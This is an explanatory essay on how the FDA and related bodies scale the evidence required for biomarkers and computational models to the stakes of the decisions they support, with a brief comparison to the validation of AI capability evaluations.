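# Matching the evidence required of a test to the stakes of the decision it supports: biomarker qualification and AI evaluations

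## Drug development tools, AI evaluations and the idea of matching evidence to use

A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as the level of a protein in the blood or the volume of a kidney, that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Companies use biomarkers at nearly every stage of drug development, from choosing a dose to showing that the drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, therefore has to decide how far to trust each biomarker. It asks for more evidence where a misleading result would do more harm, and it tolerates more uncertainty where the likely benefit is large.

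A company testing a new drug might measure a blood protein only to balance the trial, so that each treatment group has the same mix of patients with high and low levels. If the protein is unrelated to the disease, the company has wasted the money it spent measuring it, but the trial's outcome and the patients' safety are unaffected. The company might instead use the protein as proof that the drug works, arguing that the FDA should approve the drug because it lowers the protein. If the protein is unrelated to the disease, then the trial hasn't shown that the drug works, and a useless drug can reach the market.

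The Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016) puts these uses near opposite ends of a scale, with a minimal level of evidence for balancing the arms of a trial and a high level for standing in for patient benefit. But the consortium asks for more evidence for balancing when the trial tests a therapy aimed at one biological target, because a badly chosen biomarker can make the results impossible to interpret. The evidence required therefore depends on what would happen if the biomarker were wrong, as well as on the type of use.

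### Qualification and context of use

Biomarkers are one kind of drug development tool, a method that companies use to develop drugs and regulators use to review them. Another is a scale on which patients rate their own symptoms. Historically, biomarkers gained acceptance slowly, as evidence built up in the scientific and medical communities, and the FDA considered that evidence only as part of its work on a particular drug.

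The FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) defines qualification as a determination that, within a stated context of use, people can rely on a biomarker to have a specific interpretation and application in drug development and regulatory review. Any company may then use the biomarker for that purpose in any drug programme. Qualification does not clear a test for doctors to use on patients, which requires a separate decision based on separate evidence.

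The most important part of that definition is the context of use, which states what a tool is for, in whom or in what it will be used, at which stage, and for which decision. The FDA first asks for the category of biomarker. A safety biomarker, for example, reveals harm from a drug, and a prognostic biomarker indicates how a disease is likely to progress. The developer then describes the proposed use, including the stage of development and the population or model system, which might be healthy adults, patients with a lung disease, rats or cells in a dish. Each qualification effort covers a single context of use, so the FDA never qualifies a protein for all uses.

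A company or consortium that lacks the data for an ambitious use can first seek qualification for a modest one, then apply for the ambitious use after others have collected more data by using the biomarker. The FDA gives the example of a biomarker that is first used to choose doses and later becomes an endpoint, the result used to judge a drug in a trial.

An endpoint of this kind may be a surrogate endpoint, a biomarker that stands in for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers want surrogates because the events that matter to patients can be rare or take years to occur. The FDA approves new drugs for high blood pressure on evidence that they lower blood pressure, without waiting to see whether they prevent strokes. Few surrogates have better support than blood pressure. The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic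 Disease* (2010) cites an analysis of 147 randomised trials in which different classes of drug, with small exceptions, prevented heart disease and stroke about equally well for a given fall in pressure.

But blood pressure can mislead. In ALLHAT, a large trial that compared four classes of blood pressure drug, the investigators stopped the alpha blocker arm early. Patients in that arm had more cardiovascular events than patients on a diuretic, and twice the risk of congestive heart failure. Both drugs treat high blood pressure, but a blood pressure reading does not capture all of a drug's other effects on the heart. The Institute of Medicine also notes that the link between blood pressure and heart disease holds across adult age groups, sexes and ethnic groups but not in children. Differences like this are why a context of use has to name its population.

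### Two kinds of validation

The evidence for a biomarker has two parts, which people easily confuse. Analytical validation shows that a test measures accurately and repeatably. Clinical validation shows that the measurement tracks the outcome that matters. A test can pass the first and do poorly on the second. For example, drug developers widely treat a change in serum creatinine, a waste product in the blood, as the standard sign that a drug has injured the kidneys, although the FDA describes such changes as neither highly sensitive nor highly specific. Even if a laboratory measured creatinine perfectly, the test would miss some injuries and show changes when the drug had caused no injury.

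Both kinds of validation depend on how the test will be used. How accurate a test needs to be depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. The Biomarkers Consortium gives the example of an assay with a total error of 40%, which might be good enough to detect a treatment's effect in one trial of reasonable size but useless in another whose patients vary much more.

The two also depend on each other. Researchers need a reliable test before they can choose a cutoff, the value above which a result counts as positive, and they need the cutoff before they can finish validating the test. The FDA's approach is to go back and forth between the two steps. It generally expects the test to be validated by the time of the studies meant to confirm the link with patients' outcomes.

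### Where the framework came from

The word "qualification" entered the field in 2002, when the pharmaceutical researcher J. A. Wagner used it to distinguish what a biomarker means from whether an assay works. The idea of scaling the evidence to the consequences took longer to settle, and several groups contributed to it.

In a 2006 article on the cost-effectiveness of biomarkers, Williams and colleagues started from how much risk is tolerable. They argued that a biomarker deserves qualification when the added benefit from its true results exceeds the added harm to society from its false ones. This is the clearest statement of the principle, but it is hard to apply, as the Biomarkers Consortium later complained, because nobody has a good way to measure harm to society.

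In 2008, after a workshop that the FDA held with the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, Altar and colleagues tried a more practical approach. They drew up the first "evidence map", a grid that describes in words the types of evidence appropriate to different levels of risk. The consortium judged the grid too complex and thought it took too little account of the context of use. The Institute of Medicine's 2010 report did stress context, and it divided the evaluation of a biomarker into analytical validation, qualification and utilisation. In that report, "qualification" meant a step in weighing the evidence, whereas it now means a regulator's decision. The report did not set criteria that a regulator could use to decide a case.

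In August 2015 the University of Maryland's centre for regulatory science, the FDA and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that works with companies and regulators on methods for drug development, held a symposium on the question. Participants worked through case studies, some hypothetical, of safety biomarkers and of biomarkers that select patients for trials. The framework came out of a later workshop, in April 2016, as the symposium's organisers had not set out to produce one. The FDA held this workshop with the Biomarkers Consortium, a partnership run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH). A draft of the framework circulated beforehand, along with case studies on injury to the kidney, the liver and the blood vessels.

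The final version is dated 20 October 2016 and bears the name of the consortium's Evidentiary Standards Writing Group. The framework was a joint effort. The foundation's announcement, FNIH's *Framework for Biomarker Evidentiary Criteria Released* (2016), credits the foundation, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health, C-Path, PhRMA and several companies, including Genentech, Merck, Pfizer and Takeda, with input from nearly 200 scientific leaders. C-Path's *Evidentiary Considerations for Biomarker Qualification* describes the institute's members as "instrumental" in the drafting, which is C-Path's own account but is consistent with the announcement.

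The writing group took the weighing of benefits against harms from Williams and colleagues and a simplified map from Altar and colleagues, and arranged them in a sequence from the need for a biomarker to the evidence for it. It sorted the benefits, the risks and the value of each data source into broad categories rather than using a formula, because it thought nobody could yet put numbers on them. The framework can therefore support a claim that one use needs stronger evidence than another, but it cannot specify how much evidence is enough.

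### What is law and what is still a draft

Two months later, on 13 December 2016, Congress enacted the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had run a qualification programme for biomarkers since 2007. Section 507 gave qualification a statutory basis and defined the term "context of use". The Cures Act also required the FDA to publish guidance on standards for developing biomarkers.

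FDA staff, mainly in the agency's drug centre, prepared the draft guidance that followed in December 2018. It closely resembles the 2016 framework, which it acknowledges "greatly facilitated" the work. The FDA may accept weaker evidence where a biomarker's likely benefits far outweigh its risks, or where a developer has acceptable ways to limit the risks, but it expects stronger evidence where the benefits only just outweigh the risks. Like the consortium, the FDA sets no numerical threshold for how strongly a biomarker must track the outcome.

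The draft is the fullest official account of how the evidence should rise with the stakes, but it is only a recommendation. The statute makes qualification a formal decision about a stated use, whereas guidance of this kind does not bind the FDA or anyone else, even in final form. In its Federal Register notice, the FDA wrote that it expected a later, revised draft to meet the requirement in the Cures Act. In August 2026, nearly eight years after publication, the FDA's web page for the document still labelled it a draft, "not for implementation".

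The programme has also produced few decisions. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from an advocacy organisation, reports that 61 biomarker projects had entered the programme by July 2025 and eight had been qualified. About half had not got past the first of three stages, the letter of intent. Projects that went further took a median of 32 months after the FDA's decision on that letter to submit a qualification plan, and 47 months if the biomarker was a proposed surrogate endpoint. The longer delay for surrogates may reflect a heavier demand for evidence, but it could also reflect harder science.

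By the start of 2026 the FDA's website listed 11 qualified biomarkers, according to *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, an article in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. Eight of them had gone through the procedure that preceded the Cures Act. There are therefore few cases that show the principle at work, especially under the present rules.

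Friends of Cancer Research blames part of this record on the form of the FDA's decision. The evidence a biomarker needs may vary with its use, but the FDA gives a single yes or no after the developer has assembled all of it. The organization's working group wants four tiers of recognition, which would need a change in the law. Many of the group's members work for drug companies, which would gain from an easier path, and staff of C-Path and the FNIH also sat on it. The group does not dispute that the evidence should match the use, and its proposal would still require more validation for a surrogate endpoint than for an exploratory analysis.

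### The same problem in AI

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers who worry that a model could help criminals break into computers might give it copies of programs with known flaws, a set of hacking tools and a limited number of attempts, and count how often it breaks in. The tasks, the tools and the scoring are all part of the test, since a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. The FDA similarly treats a biomarker test as a system made up of the material, the assay and the rules for interpreting the measurement.

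AI developers now use such results to help decide whether to release a model, and also to screen models for further testing. One evaluation can serve both uses, just as one protein can be used to balance the groups in a trial or to justify a drug's approval. A score that wrongly indicates no danger has very different consequences in the two cases, because a later test may catch the mistake after screening, but there may be no later test after release.

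Both kinds of validation have counterparts in AI evaluations. Developers can check whether an evaluation gives the same score when repeated, which corresponds to analytical validation. They can also check whether the score tracks what the model does once people are using it. This second check, validation against real outcomes, is much harder. Should an evaluation have to meet a stricter standard on either check before a developer relies on it to release a model than before using it to decide what to test next?

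## Stating the decision and what a wrong result would cost

The 2016 framework has five components, and only the last is about evidence. In the first four, a developer describes the problem the biomarker would help to solve, the context of use, the benefits if the biomarker works and the risks if it doesn't. The order matters because nobody can judge the harm from a misleading result without knowing which decision depends on it, or the value of a good result without knowing how companies manage at present.

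### The need and the context of use

A need statement describes a gap in knowledge or a problem in drug development, such as an organ injury that existing tests detect too late. The Biomarkers Consortium expects it to cover the extent of the problem, the patients concerned, the causes, and what makes the problem hard to solve. The problem should also arise in more than one drug programme, since both the developer and the FDA will have to commit resources. If doctors can already detect an injury early and reliably, even a very accurate new biomarker for it fills only a small gap.

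In its 2018 draft guidance, the FDA also asks about the patients' medical need, which is greatest when a condition is serious and has little or no treatment. The agency may use the answer to decide which submissions to review first.

The context-of-use statement has two parts, the biomarker's category and its specific use. The biomarker might help decide who can enter a trial, which dose to test next, whether a patient should leave the trial, or whether the FDA should approve the drug. The category alone does not determine the stakes, since a response biomarker, which indicates that a drug has had a biological effect, can either guide the choice of dose or serve as a surrogate endpoint.

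The law requires much less detail than this. Section 507 defines the context of use only as the circumstances in which people will use a tool in drug development and regulatory review. The two-part statement comes from the consortium and the FDA. They also say that before writing it, developers should answer whether investigators will use the biomarker alone or with other tests, how varied the patients are, what animal studies have found, and how broad the claim is.

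### A blood test for pancreatic injury

The consortium illustrates a full statement with a hypothetical biomarker called X. Some drugs damage the acinar cells of the pancreas, which make digestive enzymes. Doctors can look for the damage by measuring two of those enzymes, amylase and lipase, in the blood. X is a blood protein that should reveal the damage earlier and in more of the people who have it.

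Under the consortium's statement, investigators may use X together with amylase and lipase in early clinical trials of limited length, in healthy volunteers and in patients without risk factors for pancreatic disease. Animal studies of the same drug, lasting about as long as the trial, must already have shown that investigators can monitor the injury and that it reverses. Investigators may then use X to decide whether to raise the dose as planned, and whether to interrupt or continue dosing.

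The category is "safety". Everything else in the statement belongs to the second part, and most of it limits the harm X could do if it were wrong. Measuring amylase and lipase gives the investigators another chance to notice an injury. Excluding patients at risk of pancreatic disease removes people whose illness might change the reading. A short trial limits how long an unnoticed injury can go on, and if the injury is reversible, a volunteer should recover once dosing stops.

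One risk remains because X is supposed to reveal damage earlier than amylase and lipase do. If X does not change despite damage, and investigators raise the dose as a result, it may be too early for the enzymes to show the mistake. The consortium tells developers to consider whether the absence of a change in a safety biomarker will support continued dosing or a higher dose. It will for X, so the statement's last clause, on dosing, deserves the closest attention.

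### What each kind of error costs

Developers have to describe separately what would happen after a false positive and after a false negative. With X, a false negative is a flat reading in someone whose pancreas the drug is injuring. After this false clearance, the investigators may keep giving the drug. A false positive is a rise in X when the pancreas is unharmed. After this false alarm, the investigators might stop raising the dose, and the company might abandon a drug that would have helped many patients.

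For a response biomarker, the consequences of the two errors are reversed. A false negative means that the drug is working but the biomarker doesn't show it, so the company may drop a useful drug. A false positive means that the biomarker shows an effect that isn't there. Patients then keep taking an ineffective drug, with its side effects, and may miss an alternative that works. The consortium therefore associates harm to patients in the trial with false negatives for a safety biomarker and with false positives for a response biomarker.

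Whether a false positive or a false negative endangers trial participants depends on what the biomarker is meant to detect. A safety biomarker is meant to detect harm, so a negative result encourages investigators to continue, and a false negative can wrongly keep participants on the drug. With a response biomarker, which is meant to detect benefit, a positive result encourages them to continue, so the dangerous error is a false positive. A single figure for overall accuracy would hide how often the dangerous error happens.

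The opposite error, a false alarm from X, can also do serious harm. It may harm no one in the trial and still deprive thousands of people of a good treatment. The consortium assesses benefits and risks from the patients' point of view, and it counts patients who might later take the drug as well as those in the trial. It also asks whether the trial will yield interpretable results, because a trial that nobody can interpret has exposed its participants to risk for nothing.

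How much harm an error does also depends on how ill the participants are. People with a severe disease and no treatment already face great harm, so a missed side effect may add little to it, and the new drug may be their best chance. Healthy volunteers get no benefit from the drug to offset an injury that X misses.

### What raises or lowers the rating

The consortium's questions amount to a checklist of features that raise or lower the amount of evidence needed. The table lists the main features, with a likely reason for each.

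| Feature of the proposed use | Evidence needed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The biomarker replaces an existing test | More | Patients lose the protection of the older test |
| It stands alone and reveals something no other test can | More still | No other result can expose a mistake |
| The claim is broad, such as the overall safety of a patient | More | The biomarker can fail in more ways |
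| The patients have many different serious diseases | More | Those diseases may also change the biomarker |
| The result supports approval in a late trial | More | A mistake can reach patients outside the trial |
| Investigators use it beside existing tests | Less | Another test may catch the mistake |
| The possible harm is reversible | Less | Patients can recover once somebody notices |
| Animal studies of the same drug support the use | Less from patients | Investigators know roughly what to expect and when |
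| It meets an unmet need | Less | Patients lose more by waiting |

A biomarker is most needed when nothing else can detect the problem, but then nothing else can reveal its mistakes either, so relying on it is also riskier.

Healthy volunteers present a similar conflict. The consortium sets a lower standard of evidence for biomarkers used in them, and it links the breadth of evidence needed to the number of variables in the population. Healthy people have fewer other conditions that might affect the biomarker, so it is easier to show that it works in them. But the consortium also recognises that volunteers have nothing to gain from the drug, which makes a missed injury harder to justify. It has no rule for weighing these considerations and leaves the developer and the FDA to discuss them.

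Unmet need is the most debatable entry in the table. The consortium argues that doing nothing also harms patients. It describes patients with a poor prognosis who, under current practice, receive too little of an experimental drug for it to help them. For these patients, even a high risk of failure may be acceptable, especially if any toxicity reverses once doctors detect it. But patients benefit only if the biomarker works, and finding that out requires evidence. Someone with an untreatable disease gains nothing from a surrogate endpoint that leads the FDA to approve a useless drug. The consortium partly answers this objection by requiring evidence that the biomarker will deliver its expected benefit, as well as evidence that limits the risk. Unmet need can then justify accepting more uncertainty, but it can't replace evidence that the biomarker works.

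Developers can also lower the rating without improving the biomarker, by reducing the damage a wrong result would do. The FDA suggests using a new safety biomarker alongside existing monitoring, as the statement for X does. In another FDA example, a company uses a prognostic biomarker to fill a trial with patients whose disease will progress quickly. If the biomarker picks the wrong patients, the trial may be too small to detect the drug's effect. The company can guard against this by analysing the data partway through and recalculating how many patients it needs.

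### The three bands

After weighing these features, the developer places the proposed use on a scale that runs from a favourable balance of benefit and risk to a challenging one. The consortium describes three bands but treats the scale as continuous, and it accepts that some biomarkers won't fit neatly into any band. Each band requires a different level of evidence, from minimal to high.

Using a biomarker to balance the groups in a trial falls in the favourable band, but it moves up the scale for the targeted therapies mentioned earlier.

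The main example in the intermediate band is enrichment, which means choosing patients who are more likely to respond to the drug or to have the medical event counted in the trial. An enriched trial can reach a clear answer with fewer patients. If the biomarker is wrong, the trial may fail, which wastes money and the participants' time but doesn't by itself put a bad drug on the market. The risk to participants depends on the trial's design, and is greater if relying on the biomarker means they miss standard treatment that would have helped them. The consortium also puts a safety biomarker in this band if investigators use it to monitor a specific organ alongside the traditional tests.

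Surrogate endpoints belong in the challenging band, because a bad endpoint can lead the FDA to approve a useless drug or reject an effective one. A safety biomarker that replaces the standard test for an organ injury also belongs there.

The consortium doesn't rate X, but X closely matches its example of a safety biomarker in the intermediate band. If investigators relied on X instead of measuring amylase and lipase, X would move to the challenging band, even though the protein and the assay would be the same.

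The band names can be misleading because they describe the balance between benefit and risk, not the size of the benefit. A use in the "favourable" band may offer only a small benefit, as long as the risk is smaller still. A surrogate endpoint may offer a very large benefit, perhaps taking years off the time needed to test a drug, and still be "challenging" because the possible harm is also large.

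### Rating influence and consequence separately

Engineers who simulate medical devices use a different method, set out in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) known as V&V 40. They rate how much a decision relies on a computational model compared with the other evidence (influence) and how serious the consequences would be if the decision were wrong (consequence). The higher the two ratings, the more credible the model has to be. The 2018 edition is still current, although ASME (2026) now calls it VVUQ 40. The model produces the evidence, as a biomarker does, and the device is the product under review.

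The idea behind the method is close to multiplying a tool's influence on a decision by the consequence of a wrong decision. A tool's errors do no harm if it has no influence, however grave the decision is, and little harm if the decision is trivial, even if the tool determines it entirely. Most users rate influence and consequence in words rather than numbers, so they combine the two ratings in a grid. V&V 40 relies on the engineer's judgement for the ratings.

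A test's influence on a decision depends on what other evidence there is. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of methods for simulating artificial heart valves, describes two uses of simulation. A simulation of how well blood flows through a valve may completely replace a laboratory test. To judge whether the valve will cause clots or damage blood cells, engineers combine simulation with experiments, so the simulation has less influence on the decision.

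ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the standard to a tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and a manufacturer uses a simulation to find the size most likely to break under repeated loading, then physically tests that size. The physical test doesn't justify a low rating for the simulation's influence, because a later test makes an earlier one less influential only if it can catch the earlier one's mistakes. If the simulation picks the wrong size, the manufacturer will test a stronger tray, the tray will pass, and nobody will learn that a weaker size exists.

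The FDA has brought the method into its own guidance. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final and covers device simulations based on physics or known mechanisms. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) uses the main concepts of V&V 40 for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The US government's database still lists it as a draft.

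The draft tells companies to state the question they want to answer, define the AI model's context of use, and then rate the "model risk" from the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA works through two invented cases. In the first, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict from laboratory values and other measurements who is at low risk, and to send those people home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. A participant who has the reaction at home could die, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. The overall model risk is therefore high.

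Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses. An AI system would examine images of every vial to check that it contains the right volume. The consequences of a wrong decision are serious, because a vial with the wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But staff would also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the AI system's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

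That rating may be too favorable because sampling, like the physical test of the knee tray, guards against only some errors. It should catch a batch that the factory filled wrongly throughout, but it could easily miss a few bad vials, and the AI system would be the only check on those.

### The international guideline for drug models

The most recent version of the method applies to computational models in drug development generally, such as those that predict how much of a drug will be in the blood after a given dose. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical guidelines, adopted it in January 2026. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), came into effect on 23 July 2026. The FDA has also issued the text as final guidance.

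Companies rate influence and consequence as low, medium or high, and must justify each rating. To rate consequence, they consider how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm might be. The overall risk is low if both ratings are low, and high if both are high. If the ratings differ, the EMA text allows the more important one to determine the overall risk. A company using these rules could argue that the vials of Drug B carry a high risk because the consequence is high, or a low risk because the influence is low. Under the FDA's draft, the same case would be medium risk. The rules therefore leave the most room for argument over tools that play a small part in very serious decisions.

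ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) applies the ratings to one case. Patients with a chronic disease receive an approved drug by infusion every four weeks, at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The company also wants to offer a fixed dose, which would be easier to give and might prevent errors in calculating doses. It has never tested a fixed dose in a trial, so it simulates the drug levels in the blood of people of different weights and compares them with the levels that proved safe and effective in its large trials.

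The company rates the model's influence as medium, because the decision also depends on the earlier clinical trials. It rates the consequence of too low a dose as low, because 95% of patients with half the usual exposure to the drug were still in the effective range. It rates the consequence of too high a dose as medium. Patients who had up to twice the usual exposure suffered no serious side effects, but the company has limited data at those levels and can't rule out a rare one. It rates both the overall consequence and the risk as medium.

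| Case | Influence | Consequence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: deciding who goes home after a dose (FDA) | High | High | High |
| Drug B: checking the volume in vials (FDA) | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed dose instead of dosing by weight (ICH) | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The company in the ICH case separately rates "model impact", which measures how far the proposal departs from what regulators normally expect. The rating is high because regulators would normally expect a clinical study of the fixed dose. Model impact doesn't change the risk rating. It mainly indicates that the company should talk to the regulator early.

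Part of the reasoning in this case is close to circular. The company rates the consequence of underdosing as low partly because a fixed dose is unlikely to reduce exposure by more than half. But the simulation is meant to predict exposure with a fixed dose. The argument is sound if the company has other evidence that such a large drop is unlikely, but if its only evidence is the simulation, it is using an untested model to argue that the model needs less testing.

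### What each method leaves out

The grid doesn't account for benefit. Two tools with the same influence on equally serious decisions get the same rating, even if one meets a desperate need and the other saves a little money. Model impact doesn't measure benefit either, since a proposal can differ greatly from normal practice without helping patients much. The 2016 framework includes need and benefit in the rating, which is fairer to patients who have no good options. However, an enthusiastic developer can then use a large but speculative benefit to argue for weaker evidence.

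A single rating for "a wrong decision" can't show that one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the Drug A case, the FDA rates the consequence of sending home someone who needs monitoring, but it doesn't discuss the opposite mistake of keeping someone in hospital for a night unnecessarily. In ICH's fixed-dose case, the company avoids this problem by rating too low and too high a dose separately. Other users of the grid could do the same for false positives and false negatives.

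The grid shows more clearly where a rating comes from. Suppose one reviewer puts X in the intermediate band and another puts it in the challenging band. Readers can't tell from the bands whether the reviewers disagree about how much investigators will rely on X or about how bad an undetected pancreatic injury would be. Separate ratings would show which, and the reviewers could then look for the facts that would settle the disagreement.

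Separate ratings also help prevent double counting. In a footnote to its draft, the FDA tells companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering how they will use the model. The sample of vials can therefore lower the rating for the AI system's influence but not the rating for consequence. The 2016 framework has no such rule. The consortium asks about other tests when the developer drafts the context of use, when the developer describes the harm from a wrong result, and when the developer considers ways to reduce the risk, so a developer could take credit for amylase and lipase each time.

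Neither method separately rates how often people will reuse the tool. A company applies the grid to one question about one product, whereas a flaw in a qualified biomarker could mislead every drug programme that uses it. The consortium treats wide use as part of the need for a biomarker, and so as a reason in its favour, but wide use also multiplies the harm from a mistake.

### How a vague statement lowers the rating

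Both methods start from the statement of use, so neither can make up for a vague one. Suppose the developer of X had written only that investigators may use X to monitor for pancreatic injury in clinical trials. That sentence would be accurate, but it would omit the other tests, the kind of volunteer or patient, the length of the trial, the animal studies and the decisions about dosing.

A reviewer who has talked to the developer will probably fill these gaps with the developer's plans. The reviewer pictures a short, early trial in which investigators also measure amylase and lipase, and puts X in the intermediate band. After the FDA qualifies X, other companies will read the same sentence without knowing those plans. One of them might drop amylase and lipase, enrol patients with a history of pancreatic disease, treat them for a year, and continue because X stayed flat. This use belongs in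 the challenging band, but X would have only the evidence required for the intermediate one.

The grid goes wrong in the same way, usually because influence is rated wrongly. A company could write that an AI model will "support" decisions about monitoring people who take Drug A, and a reader might assume that a doctor makes the final choice. In the FDA's example, the model makes it alone, so the FDA wants the context of use to state whether the company will use other information to answer the question. For Drug B, that other information is the only reason the risk is medium rather than high. If the factory stopped measuring a sample from each batch, the AI system's influence would go from low to high, and the overall risk would become high too, without any change to the system itself.

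In principle, a vague statement should increase the evidence required, because the consortium holds that a broader claim needs more evidence, and a statement without limits is as broad as a claim can be. The rating comes out too low only when the reviewer rates the use the developer has in mind instead of the riskiest use the wording allows. If reviewers always rated the riskiest use, developers would have good reason to write precise statements, because each limit they added could reduce the evidence they had to collect.

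## Setting the level of evidence the tool must reach

Once a developer has stated a use precisely and weighed its benefits and risks, the remaining task, and the fifth component of the 2016 framework, is to decide how much evidence would justify relying on the biomarker. The Biomarkers Consortium hoped that regulators could eventually derive the amount directly from the benefits and risks. In the meantime, it described in words what strong and minimal evidence look like.

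### The two ends of the scale

The consortium's guide covers seven kinds of evidence. Prospective studies collect new data to answer a question set in advance, while retrospective studies reuse existing data.

| Kind of evidence | High | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | A regulator has cleared or approved the test for sale as a diagnostic | The developer has validated the test well enough for the proposed use |
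| Scientific understanding | Researchers have established the causal links between the disease, the treatment and the biomarker | Parts of the causal chain are missing, or researchers aren't sure exactly what the test detects |
| Performance | False results are unlikely | The biomarker does better than the present method, if there is one |
| Prospective data | A randomised trial focused on the question and large enough to answer it, plus a study that confirms the result | A small or exploratory trial, or one in a narrow subgroup of the intended patients, with many measurements and no correction for chance findings |
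| Retrospective data | A large, well-controlled analysis that combines studies, or several studies that independently agree | An analysis of old data, with other existing studies that confirm it |
| Statistical link to outcomes | Conclusive in several studies | Reported in the literature |
| Usefulness of the threshold | Decisions are significantly better than under the present standard | Decisions are about as good as under the present standard, or slightly better |

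At the minimal level, the consortium tolerates trials that run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, because relying on a chance finding does little harm there. If such a trial measures 20 proteins that have nothing to do with the disease, and applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance to each, it will on average find one "link" by chance.

The guide has no column for the middle of the scale, although the consortium asks for "moderate" evidence when a biomarker is used to enrich a trial. The entries also work better as descriptions of strong and weak evidence than as requirements. In the performance row, a high level means the biomarker is rarely wrong, whereas a minimal level means only that it beats the existing method. A new marker of kidney injury could beat serum creatinine and still miss many injuries. In the assay row, the high level is a test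 that a regulator has cleared or approved, yet the consortium says elsewhere that qualification doesn't require one.

The consortium also ranks study designs from strongest to weakest: systematic reviews, prospective randomised trials, retrospective randomised trials, cohort studies (which follow people over time) and case-control studies (which compare people who had an outcome with people who didn't). In its 2018 draft guidance, the FDA gives the most weight to prospective studies designed and sized to test the link between the biomarker and the outcome. But it doesn't require clinical trial data for every use, and some developers could rely entirely on published research if they decide in advance which studies to include.

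### The FDA's sliding rule

The same draft contains a rule for moving between the two ends. If a biomarker's potential benefits far outweigh its potential risks, or the developer has acceptable ways to mitigate them, the FDA could tolerate more uncertainty and the evidence could be weaker. If the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks of relying on the biomarker, the evidence should be stronger.

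The FDA writes that the evidence "could" be weaker in the first case and "should" be stronger in the second. A developer whose tool has a large expected benefit may therefore be allowed weaker evidence, but can't count on it. A developer whose tool has only a modest expected benefit may still be allowed weaker evidence by adding good safeguards, because either condition is enough.

Under this rule, the evidence a biomarker needs depends on the benefits of using it as well as the risks. For example, two hypothetical surrogate endpoints could each lead the FDA to approve a useless drug. One is for a fatal disease with no treatment, where a trial that waited for survival results would take ten years. The other is for a mild condition with several good treatments, where a company could measure patients' symptoms directly in a few months. The second surrogate saves very little time, so its benefits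 barely outweigh its risks, and the FDA should expect stronger evidence for it.

A large benefit can reduce the evidence a biomarker needs, but it is less clear by how much. According to the consortium, a biomarker with serious consequences if it is wrong, and little advantage over the present standard, needs more data than one with mild consequences and a large benefit. That comparison doesn't settle the case of surrogate endpoints, which usually combine serious consequences with a large benefit. The consortium still wants a high level of evidence for surrogates. This is consistent with the comparison if a large benefit reduces the evidence a surrogate needs but still leaves it well above what is needed for, say, balancing the arms of a trial.

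In comments on the draft, BIO (2019), the trade association for biotechnology companies, objected that the rule suits conditions with adequate treatments but doesn't describe how the FDA would weigh benefit and risk where patients have a high unmet need. It asked the agency to add that in such areas, where patients tolerate more uncertainty, it would evaluate the biomarker "accordingly". The rule arguably covers these patients already, since a biomarker that speeds up work on an untreatable disease has a larger benefit. But BIO had a point about whose tolerance counts, because the FDA's draft refers to tolerance for uncertainty without saying whether patients help set it.

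### Filling in the grid

The consortium designed a grid for recording what evidence a particular use requires. The middle column lists the requirement for each kind of evidence, based on the context of use. Developers use the "above" and "below" columns on either side to show how their existing evidence compares with that requirement. They can add or change rows to suit the biomarker.

The consortium supplied only generic requirements, so the entries below are invented. They show how a developer might use the grid for X, the hypothetical blood protein that reveals drug injury to the pancreas.

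| Criterion | What the use requires | What the developer has | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | A test that gives consistent results at every trial site | A test validated in one laboratory | Below |
| Scientific understanding | A plausible reason for injured cells to release X | A known mechanism, confirmed in animals and people | Above |
| Performance | A rise earlier than amylase and lipase, and no rise when a drug injures other organs | An early rise in rats given three toxic drugs, with no data on other organs | Below |
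| Types of data | A study in people and a second one that confirms it | One small study in people | Below |
| Statistics | A cutoff at least as useful as those for amylase and lipase | No cutoff yet | Below |

The consortium has no rule for whether exceeding the requirement in one row can make up for falling short in another. The FDA considers the strength of the data together with the biological rationale, so a well-understood mechanism might compensate for a somewhat weaker statistical link. Nothing can compensate for a bad assay, because the FDA won't qualify a biomarker that nobody can measure reliably.

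The developer proposes the middle column, and the FDA can ask for changes during early discussions. The consortium expects the agreed requirements to stay the same until the FDA decides, unless the context of use changes, but this expectation doesn't bind the agency. Setting the requirements before the data arrive makes it harder for the developer to lower them after a disappointing study or for the FDA to raise them after a good one. The two sides return to the grid as results come in and again at the end.

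Under the procedure that followed the Cures Act, the qualification plan is the natural place for such an agreement. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* explains that the FDA has six months to review the plan, and that the developer expands an accepted plan into the full package of evidence.

The FDA also wants developers to write their analysis plan, when possible, before anyone unblinds the data, so that the analysts don't yet know which participants had which biomarker results. Developers can still use a finished trial whose outcomes are known, as long as nobody has analysed the biomarker and they write the plan for the new analysis first.

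### From a statistical link to a usable cutoff

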